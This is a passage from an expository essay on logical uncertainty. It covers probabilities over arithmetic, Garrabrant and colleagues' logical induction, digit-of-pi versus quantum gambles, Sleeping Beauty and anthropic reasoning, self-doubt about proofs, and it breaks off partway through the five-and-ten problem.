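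Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this result. Their 1982 framework for probabilities over such languages includes certainty about arithmetic, but they required P to be definable only for simple empirical statements. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, which was to express more complicated hypotheses.

Gaifman's condition, which seems harmless, can cause the trouble. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation settles whether any given number is a counterexample, so a reasoner who is certain of all such calculations gives each case a probability of 0 or 1. If the conjecture is true, the probability of a counterexample among the first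 n numbers is 0 for every n, and by Gaifman's condition the probability of any counterexample at all is also 0. The reasoner must therefore be certain of the conjecture if it is true, whether or not anyone could ever prove it. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to every sentence of arithmetic, which leads back to Tarski's theorem.

They then try a weaker requirement, based on what the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove. The reasoner must be certain of every theorem. If the axioms prove that two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. A truth that the axioms can't prove may now have a probability below 1.

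Definable functions of this kind exist. A procedure can construct one by going through all the sentences in a fixed order. It accepts each sentence unless the axioms and earlier choices refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1, and all others get 0. Averaging several such functions, each built from a different starting set, gives intermediate probabilities that a reasoner can revise by conditioning.

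A program can approach these probabilities by assuming that a sentence has no refutation until it finds one. Each answer changes only finitely often, but the program can never establish that an answer is final, because a refutation might still turn up. Mercier and colleagues consider such a probability function useless to finite beings. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve with more data, and no such rate exists here.

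They also prove that no function of this kind is computable. If a program could compute one, a second program could go through the sentences in order, marking each true or false so that all its choices so far had positive joint probability. At least one choice would always work, and the second program could find it by approximating the probabilities closely enough. It would then answer every question of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

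### Sentences priced as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction allows a reasoner to be uncertain of some theorems at any given time. It requires only that the reasoner's credences improve as it thinks, so that no practical betting strategy can exploit them forever.

Every day the reasoner publishes prices for shares in sentences of arithmetic. A share is worth £1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price in pounds is the reasoner's credence in that sentence. A separate process works slowly through proofs and announces more theorems each day. The reasoner should give high prices to sentences that will be proved, and low prices to sentences that will be refuted, well before the process reaches them.

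The reasoner faces traders, which are programs that read the day's prices and calculate how many shares in which sentences to buy or sell. Each trader must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. So a trader can detect patterns, but on day n it usually can't finish a calculation that takes 2ⁿ steps.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares without knowing which sentences are true. They consider every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that fits the theorems announced so far and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". If a share in a sentence and a share in its negation each cost £0.40, a trader can buy both for £0.80. Together the shares are worth £1 under every such assignment, so the trader gains £0.20 even if nobody ever proves or disproves the sentence.

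A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without bound while its possible losses stay within some fixed limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

About one in ten statements of the form "the nth decimal of pi is a 7" are true. If the reasoner prices a share in every such statement at £0.30, a trader who sells one share in each receives £0.30 every time and pays out £1 only when the statement is true. The trader therefore gains an average of about £0.30 − £0.10 = £0.20 a share.

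The trader also has to limit its losses, because each 7 costs it £0.70 and several may come close together. It can start with £1, wait for the process to settle each digit before selling shares in the next, and always sell half as many shares as it has pounds. Each digit other than 7 then multiplies its money by 1.15, and each 7 multiplies it by 0.65. After 100 digits that include ten 7s, the trader has 1.15⁹⁰ × 0.65¹⁰, or about £3,900. It can never lose more than its original £1, and its gains have no limit. The criterion forbids this, so the prices can't stay at £0.30.

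The prices can't settle at £0.05 either, since a buyer would then gain £0.05 a share on average. If no efficient trader can tell in advance which digits are 7s, the prices must approach £0.10. By the same reasoning, the price of "the nth decimal is even" must approach £0.50 if half the digits are even.

For any consistent theory that supplies the theorems, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable reasoner that meets the criterion. It runs through a list that eventually includes every efficient trader, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's order to change smoothly with the price. For example, a trader that buys below £0.50 and sells above it must buy less and less as the price nears £0.50, so at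 exactly £0.50 it doesn't trade.

### Convergence, calibration and outpacing deduction

Several theorems follow from the criterion, and most of their proofs show that some trader could get rich if the prices lacked the property in question.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below £0.40 and rising above £0.60 for ever, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining £0.20 each time and never risking more than £0.40. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, so in the limit the reasoner is certain of every theorem. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

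Good behaviour in the limit is a weak guarantee, as an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows. Consider the statements that a program will output 0 when given the number 7 and that it will output 1 on the same input. A reasoner could be certain of both until it ran the program, then correct itself, and still have perfect beliefs in the limit. A sensible reasoner would notice much earlier that the two can't both be true.

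The theorems on outpacing deduction show that if an efficient program lists one provable statement each day, the price of the nth statement on day n must approach £1, even if proving that statement takes vastly longer than n days. If the price were below £0.90 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the statement to be proved, collect at least £0.10 of profit and buy again. The trader would never have more than £0.90 at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. The reasoner therefore learns to give the statements in the list high probabilities before it can prove them individually.

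Calibration means that claims with a credence of about 0.3 turn out true about 30% of the time. Logical inductors provably satisfy a qualified version of this. It applies to any efficiently computable list of statements that the process will eventually settle. If the reasoner prices infinitely many of them between £0.25 and £0.35, and the proportion of true ones among those approaches a limit, that limit lies between 0.25 and 0.35. If the proportion approaches no limit, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily near it, infinitely often. It may leave the range in between, partly because a trader who spots an error may have to wait a very long time to be paid.

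### No deadline for good prices

None of these theorems gives a date by which the prices will be good. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the resulting sequence would still meet the criterion, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those days. A reasoner could therefore price "the quadrillionth digit is even" at £0.99 today for no reason and still be a logical inductor.

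The result of Mercier and colleagues implies that a better algorithm could not remove this weakness entirely. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of its limit. One could then compute the limiting prices by waiting until that day. But the limiting prices give every theorem probability 1 and obey the axioms of probability, and no computable function does both. So no such program can exist if the logical inductor covers standard arithmetic.

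The calculation of any given digit of pi must eventually end, but that is little help to someone who has to bet on the digit today. A probability that becomes accurate only once the calculation is complete adds no information beyond the calculation's result.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. They have shown that a computable reasoner can be uncertain about theorems in a principled way, and can learn from patterns in mathematics, without being logically omniscient. Their result does not guarantee that any particular credence is right on any particular day.

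### The case for 1/2 on the coin and on the digit

A credence of 1/2 in heads has support because about half of many earlier tosses of similar coins landed heads, and nothing suggests that this toss was different. The support for a credence of 1/2 in an even digit is similar. Of the first million decimals of pi, 499,748 (49.97%) are even, and nobody knows of any feature of the quadrillionth position that would favour an even or odd digit. Nobody has proved that the proportion of even digits approaches one half, so that general rule also rests on the digits already computed.

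Savage's 1967 paper contains an early version of the principle used here, that a good reasoner who knows nothing bearing on a mathematical claim should go by how often similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is difficult to state formally. One reason is that "similar" can mean many things. The buyer whose die picked one of six decimals of pi could compare that decimal with all the decimals and get 1/2, or with just those six and get 1/3. The coin raises the same question, since one can compare the toss with all coin tosses or only with those by the same person.

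The sure-loss and accuracy arguments count against a credence of 1/2 for the digit but not against a credence of 1/2 in heads, because both faces of the coin are logically possible. The arguments no longer count against 1/2 for the digit if one accepts Hacking's view that a world remains possible for a person until that person has ruled it out. Someone who rejects Hacking's view can still use 1/2 as the best available estimate, but has to regard it as an imperfection.

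An advance in mathematics could also make 1/2 a bad price for a bet on the digit, but it would not change the right credence in heads. If a mathematician found a fast method for calculating distant decimal digits of pi, anyone betting at that price might be betting against someone who had the method.

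## Weighing a gamble that comes out the same way everywhere

Someone who thinks a distant digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even may still have a reason to treat it differently from a random event. Suppose an engineer builds two doomsday devices, each with a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. The first fires a photon at a half-silvered mirror and goes off if the photon bounces back. The second goes off if the quadrillionth digit of pi is odd. Some people who had to switch on one of the devices would choose the one that uses the photon.

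Their reason comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own world. On this view, the photon destroys the Earth in half the worlds and spares it in the rest. Pi is the same in all of them, so the digit destroys either every Earth or none.

"Half the worlds" is a simplification, because quantum mechanics assigns weights to branches rather than counting them. After the photon has reached the mirror but before anyone has seen the result, an observer who knows all this can still be unsure which branch they are in. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, trace quantum probability to this indexical uncertainty and argue against treating every branch as equally probable. For this mirror, the two results have equal weight, so each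 has probability 1/2.

### What half the worlds are worth

Let x be the fraction of worlds that survive and u(x) the value of that outcome, on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The photon device is sure to leave half the worlds, so its value is u(1/2). The digit device leaves all or none, so its value is

½ × u(0) + ½ × u(1) = 1/2.

If each additional world adds the same value, then u(x) = x and the devices are equally bad. But someone who cares most that humanity survives somewhere might have u(x) = √x, which makes the photon device worth about 0.71. This person would even prefer it to a digit device that goes off only on a 0, 1 or 2, which has a 30% chance of destroying everything and so is worth 0.70. With u(x) = x², the photon device is worth only 0.25, and the digit device is better. In general, if a device has a chance p of sparing the Earth, it is worth u(p) with a photon trigger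 and p with a digit trigger. These are equal for every p only if u is linear.

A non-linear u conflicts with the independence axiom, one of the usual assumptions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is. Suppose the person with the square-root values can save one half of the worlds by giving up something worth 0.5 on the same scale. This is worthwhile if the other half is doomed, because the value rises from 0 to 0.71, but not if the other half is safe, because the value rises only from 0.71 to 1. The choice between saving this half (A) and not saving it (B) therefore depends on what happens to the other half (C), which the axiom rules out.

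That would be strange with an ordinary gamble, because if C happens, neither A nor B does. Under indexical uncertainty, C also happens, in another place. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* suggests that the axiom doesn't make sense here, and that expected utility theory may therefore not apply.

A defender of linear values can object that a person with square-root values has to know how things are going in worlds nobody here can visit or affect before deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster. The people who die in one branch are also no better off because others survive elsewhere. Still, it is coherent to want human life and culture to continue somewhere, and deciding the gamble with the photon makes that more likely.

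### One digit for all worlds, or one for each

Even for people with non-linear values, a logical gamble can be worth the same as a quantum one. Suppose there are a million worlds and the device in each uses a different distant digit of pi. Each digit's parity is a matter of logic, and a person who knows of no connection between the digits has a credence of 1/2 that any given digit is even. But that person should be about 95% confident that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the worlds will survive. With u(x) = √x, the arrangement is worth 0.71, the same as the photon gamble.

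Most of the difference disappears with far fewer digits. Two worlds with separate digits have a 1/4 chance of both surviving and a 1/2 chance of exactly one surviving, so the gamble is worth 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.60. With ten worlds and ten digits, it is worth 0.70.

The difference can also appear without any logical uncertainty. A reader's comment in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* separates doubt about one's location among the worlds from doubt about the state of all the worlds together. An unmeasured constant of nature, if every world shares it, belongs to the second kind. Only observation can reveal it, yet a device that depends on whether its twentieth decimal is odd would destroy either every Earth or none. For someone with square-root values, the four devices compare as follows:

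| | Same result in every world | Results vary between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation would settle it | One digit of pi for all: 0.50 | A separate digit for each: 0.71 |
| Only observation would settle it | A shared constant of nature: 0.50 | A photon at a mirror: 0.71 |

The values differ between the columns but not between the rows. This person cares whether the results are perfectly correlated across worlds. When a gamble depends on a single mathematical fact, the results always are, which is why logical uncertainty seemed to be responsible for the difference.

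### The loss of every copy

Another explanation is that people who choose the photon are reacting to the thought of all their copies disappearing. They might not care which trigger the device used if it kicked a puppy instead of destroying the Earth, or if 1% of the worlds were certain to survive.

The second case can separate the two explanations. With u(x) = √x and 1% of the worlds safe, the digit device is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and the photon device is still worth about 0.71, so a person with these values should still prefer the photon device. But suppose nearly all the value comes from having any survivors at all, so that u(0) = 0 and u(x) = 0.9 + 0.1x for every x above 0. In the original case, the photon device is then worth 0.95 and the digit device 0.50, but once 1% of the worlds are safe, both are worth 0.9505.

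So a person whose preference vanishes in this way also has a non-linear u, with a jump at zero. Both explanations attribute the preference to the person's values, but they differ on the shape of those values. The puppy example shows that the values may be linear for one kind of harm and not for another.

### Sleeping Beauty with a digit in place of the coin

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the kind of uncertainty seems to affect the credence itself. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) describes the standard version. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

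"Halfers" answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday she would wake up, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Many rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should use the ordinary probability for each possible world and then reason as if they were a random pick from the observers in that world. "Thirders" answer 1/3. They often rely on the self-indication assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what they know. Thirders assign 1/3 to each of the three possible awakenings, which are Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails.

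If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, the thirder's credence in heads rises to 1/2. The halfer's rises from 1/2 to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, which seems too high for a fair coin. Philosophers still argue about the problem. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) defends 1/3 with an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream each day.

In another version, the experimenters use the quadrillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, waking Beauty once if it is even ("heads") and twice if it is odd ("tails"). Some people who answer 1/3 for a quantum coin answer 1/2 here. On the many-worlds view, a quantum coin makes all three awakenings real, and Beauty is wondering which of them she is having. With the digit, either the one heads awakening is real or the two tails awakenings are. The other parity is logically inconsistent, so it contains no awakenings to count. Beauty wakes whichever parity the digit has,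 so she keeps her credence of 1/2.

A thirder who accepts the self-indication assumption can reply that the assumption counts all observers who might exist for all one knows, whether or not they are all real. Until Beauty has computed the digit, all three awakenings might exist in that sense, so her answer is still 1/3. To answer differently in the two cases, a person needs a rule that counts only real observers and treats quantum alternatives as real.

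Correlation matters here as it did with the devices. Suppose the experimenters run the experiment 1,000 times with 1,000 different digits, about half of them even. There will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of all awakenings follow heads, just as with coins. If they use the same digit every time, there will be either 1,000 awakenings, all after heads, or 2,000, all after tails, so the proportion following heads will be 1 or 0.

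### What Beauty should pay

Bets might seem a good way to find out which credence is right. Armstrong supposes that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she always pays £x, she loses £x after heads and gains 2 × £(1 − x) after tails, because she buys twice. On Sunday, her expected total is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should want to buy at any price below 67p. That looks like a victory for the thirders, who give tails a credence of 2/3.

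But the calculation used a credence of 1/2, and the extra value came from buying twice. If Beauty cares about the average result of her awakenings instead of the total, she expects ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and should pay no more than 50p. Armstrong concludes that the right price depends on how Beauty's awakenings value one another, and argues that probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

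Beauty's decision also depends on whether she takes into account that she will choose the same way both times. At a price of 60p, a halfer who considers only the coupon in front of her expects to lose 10p and refuses it. A halfer who counts both purchases after tails expects to gain ½ × 80p − ½ × 60p = 10p and buys. A thirder who considers only one coupon expects to gain about 7p and also buys. A thirder who counted both purchases would pay up to 80p, so at 75p she would buy and lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. As Armstrong notes, an observer therefore can't work out Beauty's credence from her purchases alone. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, on beliefs about who and where one is, likewise warns against settling the dispute with bets.

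These sums stay the same if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/2 for the digit and 1/3 for the coin, and who wants to maximize their expected total, should pay up to 67p in both cases.

### Probability or degree of caring

The coupon can be worth 67p either because tails is twice as probable as heads, or because the two are equally probable and tails has twice as much at stake. Expected utility multiplies probability by stakes, so doubling either has the same effect on a choice. One can therefore hold that indexical uncertainty isn't really a matter of belief.

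Updateless choice, introduced earlier, supports this view. A person choosing a policy for all their copies compares what the whole world would be like under each policy, without asking which copy they are. For them, preferring a 99% chance of being a rewarded copy to a 1% chance means preferring a world where 99% of the copies are rewarded to one where 1% are. The weight they give each copy is then part of their values, while doubt about a digit of pi is still part of their beliefs, because it is doubt about what the whole world is like.

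*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* applies this to everyday decisions. Taking an umbrella helps the versions of a person who will get rained on and burdens the others, and the essay treats the choice of which versions to favour as a personal value judgement. It rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal that people should care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity.

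One objection is that values are too unconstrained to replace probabilities. Someone who cared mainly about the happiest worlds might never carry an umbrella, and on this view they would be odd only in their tastes. According to *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, weighting worlds by happiness is no crazier, before any evidence comes in, than weighting them by simplicity. People who think there is a fact about which worlds exist, and how much of each, will find that hard to accept.

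Another difficulty is that the same trick seems to work on logical uncertainty. Most people would pay a penny to protect their family from a device that goes off if a distant digit is even, and another penny if it goes off when the digit is odd. They act as if they cared about both cases, although one is impossible. Once they know the digit, they stop caring about the other case, because it contains nobody to protect. By contrast, a hotel guest who learns that he is in room 1 can still care about the guest in room 2, who is just as real. This is a good reason to treat logical and observational uncertainty differently, even if they enter the formula in the same way.

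Whether a weight expresses belief or caring can change a choice when one person acts for another. Suppose a machine copies a friend and puts the copies in rooms 1 and 2, and the friend gives room 1 a weight of 90%. A benefactor can send £10 to room 1 or £12 to room 2. If the 90% is a belief, and the benefactor thinks each room equally likely, the £12 gift is better, with an expected value of £6 against £5. If the weights express how much the friend cares about each copy, the £10 gift is better, with a weighted value of £9 against £1.20.

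### When mathematics fixes the number of observers

Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment to discredit the self-indication assumption. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, T1 with a trillion trillion observers and T2 with a trillion times as many, and are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already a trillion times more likely. The view that Beauty should answer 1/3 leads to a similar conclusion, as *The unpresumptuous philosopher* points out, because a version of her problem with a trillion awakenings after tails has virtually the same structure.

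Some people accept the philosopher's conclusion. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends it for theories that are about equally likely before anyone counts observers. The defense doesn't extend to a crazy theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes", because that theory's tiny prior probability cancels the boost it gets from having more observers.

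*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (Pereira, 2020) gives a harder version of the case. The physicists know that either T1 or T2 is logically impossible, but not which, and a team of logicians is about to find out. The self-indication assumption still favours T2 by a trillion to one, so the philosopher claims to know the result of a proof by counting people. A low prior for T2 does not avoid this result if the logicians have no reason to favour either theory.

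Pereira hypothesizes that every objectively plausible way for things to be exists somewhere. If that includes universes of both types, a trillion times as many observers live in the larger type, and the philosopher's odds are right. If one type is impossible, its observers never existed and the odds stay even. In the story *The presumptuous philosopher's presumptuous friend*, both alternatives exist. Someone builds one hotel with a million rooms and another with a single room, and puts copies of the same two people in every room. The philosopher gives odds of a million to one that they are in the big hotel. These odds are much easier to accept, though the friend calls them rubbish.

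A head count can in principle be evidence about mathematics. Suppose a motel has 100 rooms if a distant digit is even and 10 if it is odd, and 100 travellers enter a draw for the rooms. A traveller who gets one should raise their credence in an even digit from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. If the motel had promised that traveller a room in either case, their credence would stay at 1/2. The self-indication assumption treats existing as like winning a room in the draw, and its critics deny that there was a draw. The dispute is the same whether the number of rooms depends on a digit or on a builder's coin toss.

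The rival self-sampling assumption has a similar problem. Pereira imagines Adam and Eve, the first two people, who know pi to only two decimal places and resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is a 7. If they had a child and the total number of people eventually reached two billion, their chance of being among the first two would be one in a billion. The assumption therefore implies that they should go from a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7 to near certainty, although it is actually a 9.

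In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Wei Dai turns the original story into a choice about whether to run an experiment that costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, they will build a power plant, which will explode and kill someone if T1 is true. An updateless chooser keeps a credence of 1/2 in each theory, but the same decision occurs a trillion times as often if T2 is true. So for every death that skipping the experiment would cause under T1, it would save a trillion people a dollar each under T2. This trade-off is the same even if one of the theories is logically impossible, provided the chooser still gives each a credence of 1/2. Someone can accept these odds and still insist on the experiment because they think a death matters more than a trillion people saving a dollar each.

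## Allowing for errors in one's own reasoning and for one's own choice

People can be unsure about themselves as well as about coins and digits. A mathematician may wonder whether a proof she has just finished is sound, how confident she will be in the result tomorrow, or whether she will decide to publish it. Her doubts about her future beliefs and choices are partly observational, because she doesn't know her own brain well enough to calculate what it will do. But a computer program's beliefs and choices follow from its code and the data it receives, so if it has a copy of its code and has received the data, its doubts about them are purely logical.

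### A proof as the reading of a fallible instrument

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Reviewers found a gap that summer, and Wiles repaired the proof in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. A finished proof is strong evidence for its conclusion, but even an expert's proof may contain a mistake.

Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture and tries to prove it. From her record with similar problems, she expects to find an apparent proof 60% of the time if the conjecture is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The prior chance that it is true and she finds an apparent proof is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The prior chance that it is false and she finds one is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If she finds one, she should raise her credence to 0.3 / 0.325, or about 0.92. If she doesn't, she should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.475), or about 0.30. A ticket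 that pays £10 if the conjecture is true is worth £5 to her before the attempt and about £9.23 after she finds an apparent proof.

The calculation is the same as for the friend who peeked under the cup, with the mathematician's own reasoning in place of the friend. The conjecture is a logical matter, but she treats it as if it were observational. Her evidence is that she found an apparent proof, which she could not have predicted with certainty, and she learned her error rates from experience. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, the philosopher Christensen observes that thinking about oneself is in some ways much like thinking about other people or inanimate things. The mathematician applies this idea by treating her own reasoning as a measuring instrument.

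A second apparent proof by an unrelated method, with the same error rates, would raise her credence from about 0.92 to about 0.99. Rereading the first proof helps much less, because people tend to miss the same mistake twice. If she would catch a real mistake only 20% of the time, rereading the proof and finding no mistake raises her credence only to about 0.94.

### Why self-doubt conflicts with certainty about theorems

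Self-doubt affects ordinary beliefs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who identifies someone and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially after stress. It is hard to know how much she should lower her confidence. The axioms of probability allow her to lower it because nothing she knows rules out that she picked the wrong person, whereas they don't allow a mathematician to become less confident in a theorem.

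Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, bases an argument on this difference. Let T be a theorem that someone has proved, and let M be the claim that a mistake in their thinking has led them to believe T when it is false. M can be true only if T is false, so their credence that T is false must be at least as high as their credence in M. Anyone who gives M any positive credence must therefore have a credence below 1 in T, but the probability axioms require exactly 1.

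People usually object to logical omniscience because they can't achieve it, but here the person could easily be certain of T and would be less reasonable for it. Christensen would not bet his house against a nickel that such a proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, that bet is favourable only when the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million.

The conflict also affects claims that have nothing to do with logic. Suppose the person has a credence of 0.08 that T is false and 0.5 that the covered coin shows heads. Because T is a theorem, the claim "either T is false or the coin shows heads" is logically equivalent to "the coin shows heads", so its credence should be 0.5. But "T is false" and "the coin shows heads" can't both be true, so by the rule for adding probabilities the credence should be 0.58.

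Christensen argues that a proof of T doesn't justify complete certainty, even though it is also a proof that M is false. In his example, a logician finishes a proof and then hears from a trusted colleague that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it prone to mistakes in reasoning, and they don't notice any impairment. Dismissing this news because "the proof shows that I made no mistake" would be plainly irrational, even for someone who happened to be immune. Suppose that the mathematician with the 0.5 prior learns that she has taken the drug, and that affected people find apparent proofs 60% of the time whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is false, her chance of finding an apparent proof is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5945. Her credence should then be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5945), or about 0.50, so the apparent proof provides almost no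 evidence.

Christensen extends the argument to an ideal reasoner who never makes a logical mistake but has limited evidence about other things, including herself. A perfect record so far can't rule out a mistake in her next proof. Nor can she establish her reliability by proving 10,000 theorems and inferring from her certainty in each that she got them all right, which would be like checking a fuel gauge against its own reading.

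She therefore can't meet three demands at once: respecting logic, following her evidence, and allowing for the reliability of her own thinking. If she might have made a mistake about T, her beliefs are already flawed, because she is either ignoring that possibility or less than certain of a logical truth. Christensen calls this a Murphy's Law for epistemology. He keeps all three demands as ideals and thinks they have to be balanced, as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

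### Whether an ideal reasoner would share the doubt

Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, objects that no evidence could support M. Since T is a logical truth, any evidence implies it, and it is hard to see how evidence that implies a claim could be a reason to doubt it. Ordinary people may doubt T because they can't see everything their evidence implies, but an ideal reasoner can. Schwarz suspects that Christensen wrongly assumes that an ideal reasoner arrives at logical truths by reasoning. In the standard theory she is certain of them because her credences obey the probability axioms, so a fault in her reasoning is as irrelevant as a fault in a calculator she never used. She could even test her reasoning by doing proofs and comparing the results with what she already knew.

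This defends the ideal by making it very unlike a person. Schwarz calls reasoning a sign of cognitive imperfection, and he is inclined to agree that ordinary people should lose confidence when they learn that their reasoning is unreliable.

Declan Smithies also holds that an ideal reasoner should stay certain. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper tests Smithies's view with the example of Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who writes a flawless proof and then learns that someone slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. On Smithies's view, if she is ideal, she must think that her proof is probably flawed but its conclusion is certainly true. Skipper objects that she would then have to consider herself lucky to have reached a truth through a bad proof. After many such proofs, she would have to believe she had had an incredible run of luck.

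Skipper also rejects Christensen's balance of ideals. It makes demands on Dr. Smart that nobody could satisfy together, and it doesn't determine which one she should give up, although the story strongly suggests that she should give up her certainty about the theorem. He concludes that even ideal rationality doesn't require logical omniscience. Logic may instead govern how people should reason, without requiring them to end up with any particular set of beliefs.

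However, Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that if a theory stops requiring certainty about logic, it also loses requirements of consistency. Take the logical truth that if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal. Someone with a credence of only 0.9 in it can have a credence of 0.8 that all humans are mortal and 0.7 that Socrates is, without breaking any other rule. The theory can then no longer criticise them for being surer of the general claim than of a case it covers. Titelbaum also argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. It follows that when two equally well-informed people disagree, the one who assessed the evidence correctly should keep their view. This advice is hard to follow because both will think they assessed it correctly.

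The standard theory can't represent the effect of the drugged coffee, because conditioning never moves a credence of 1. Treating the proof as an instrument reading does represent it, but Christensen worries that this ignores whether the reasoning was any good. He imagines two people with equally good track records, Cherry and Kelly, who reach the same conclusion, Cherry by flawless reasoning and Kelly by mistaken reasoning. The instrument method gives them the same credence, although Cherry's confidence seems more rational. This objection has little force for betting, because a buyer who knows only their records should pay the same for a ticket on either person's conclusion, and Cherry and Kelly know no more than that about their own reliability.

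### A claim about one's own credence

The instrument method runs into trouble when the claim in doubt depends on the reasoner's own credence. An instrument is useful partly because reading it doesn't change what it measures, but in this case forming a credence can change whether the claim is true.

Suppose a reasoner can know exactly what credence it has in the claim "at noon tomorrow, this reasoner's credence in this very claim will be below 0.8". If it plans to have a credence below 0.8 at noon, the claim will be true, so its credence should be 1. If it plans on 0.8 or higher, the claim will be false, so its credence should be 0. Whatever credence it settles on, knowing that credence gives it a reason to change it. Demski and Garrabrant compare problems of this kind to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route.

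A logical inductor sets prices for claims that no efficient trader can exploit for ever. It can price claims about its own prices because it is never quite certain what those prices are. Suppose that each day there is a new claim, "today's price for this claim is below £0.80", and that a share in it pays £1 if it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices approach £0.80, since a trader could otherwise exploit them. If the price were £0.70 on infinitely many days, the claims for those days would be true, and a buyer would gain £0.30 a share. If it were £0.90 on infinitely many days, those claims would be false, and a seller would keep the full £0.90.

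The price can be slightly below £0.80 on some days, making the claim true, and slightly above on others, making it false. It does not have to end up on one side, because no trader's orders can jump from heavy buying at £0.799999 to heavy selling at £0.800001. In the long run the claim should be true on roughly 80% of days, or a patient trader could profit by always buying or always selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a person whose friend owns a brain scanner precise enough to read off credences. As the scan approaches, the person's credence in the claim gets so close to 0.8 that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that value. They can still bet sensibly, since a ticket that pays £10 if the claim is true is worth about £8 to them.

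This trouble arises with both observational and logical uncertainty. The person with the scanner is uncertain about the state of their brain, which is observational, whereas the uncertainty of a program that knows its own code is logical. Both find the question hard to settle because forming an opinion changes the answer, which never happens with a covered coin or a digit of pi.

### Taking five dollars because of a proof

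An agent's beliefs about its own choice can also affect that choice, and an absurd belief can become true because the agent holds it. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should obviously take the $10.

If the agent knows its own program and is logically omniscient, it is certain which bill it will take. If it will take the $10 bill, its credence in taking the $5 is 0, so calculating the expected value conditional on taking the $5 gives 0/0. An agent that isn't omniscient may have the same problem, since it may work out its choice before acting.

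An agent could try to rely on proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the program that pays it, which pays the value of the bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

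It seems that no such proof could exist, because taking the $10 pays $10. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0", and consider what would follow if P had a proof:

1. The agent would find the proof, given enough time.
2. Since the proof ranks $5 above $10, the agent would take the $5.
3. It would then get $5, which makes the first half of P true.
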